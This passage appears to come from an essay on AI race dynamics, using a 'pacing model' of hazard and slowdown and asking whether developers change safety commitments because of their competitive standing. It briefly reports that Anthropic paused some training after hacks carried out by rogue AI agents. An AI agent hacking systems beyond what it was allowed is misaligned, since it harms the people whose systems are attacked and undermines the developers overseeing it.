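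Anthropic learned little from this news about whether it was ahead of OpenAI. The news suggested instead that the technology was more dangerous than Amodei had thought. In the pacing model, this corresponds to a higher hazard, which makes a slowdown more attractive to every firm. Anthropic had already paused some training after a series of hacks by AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2 September).

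No developer has been shown to have changed a safety commitment solely because it learned how far ahead or behind it was. Companies rarely publish what their executives knew when they made a decision, and competition is a more respectable reason than profit to give for weakening a promise. Internal documents could distinguish the two motives, and the subscribers' lawsuit might eventually make some of them public.
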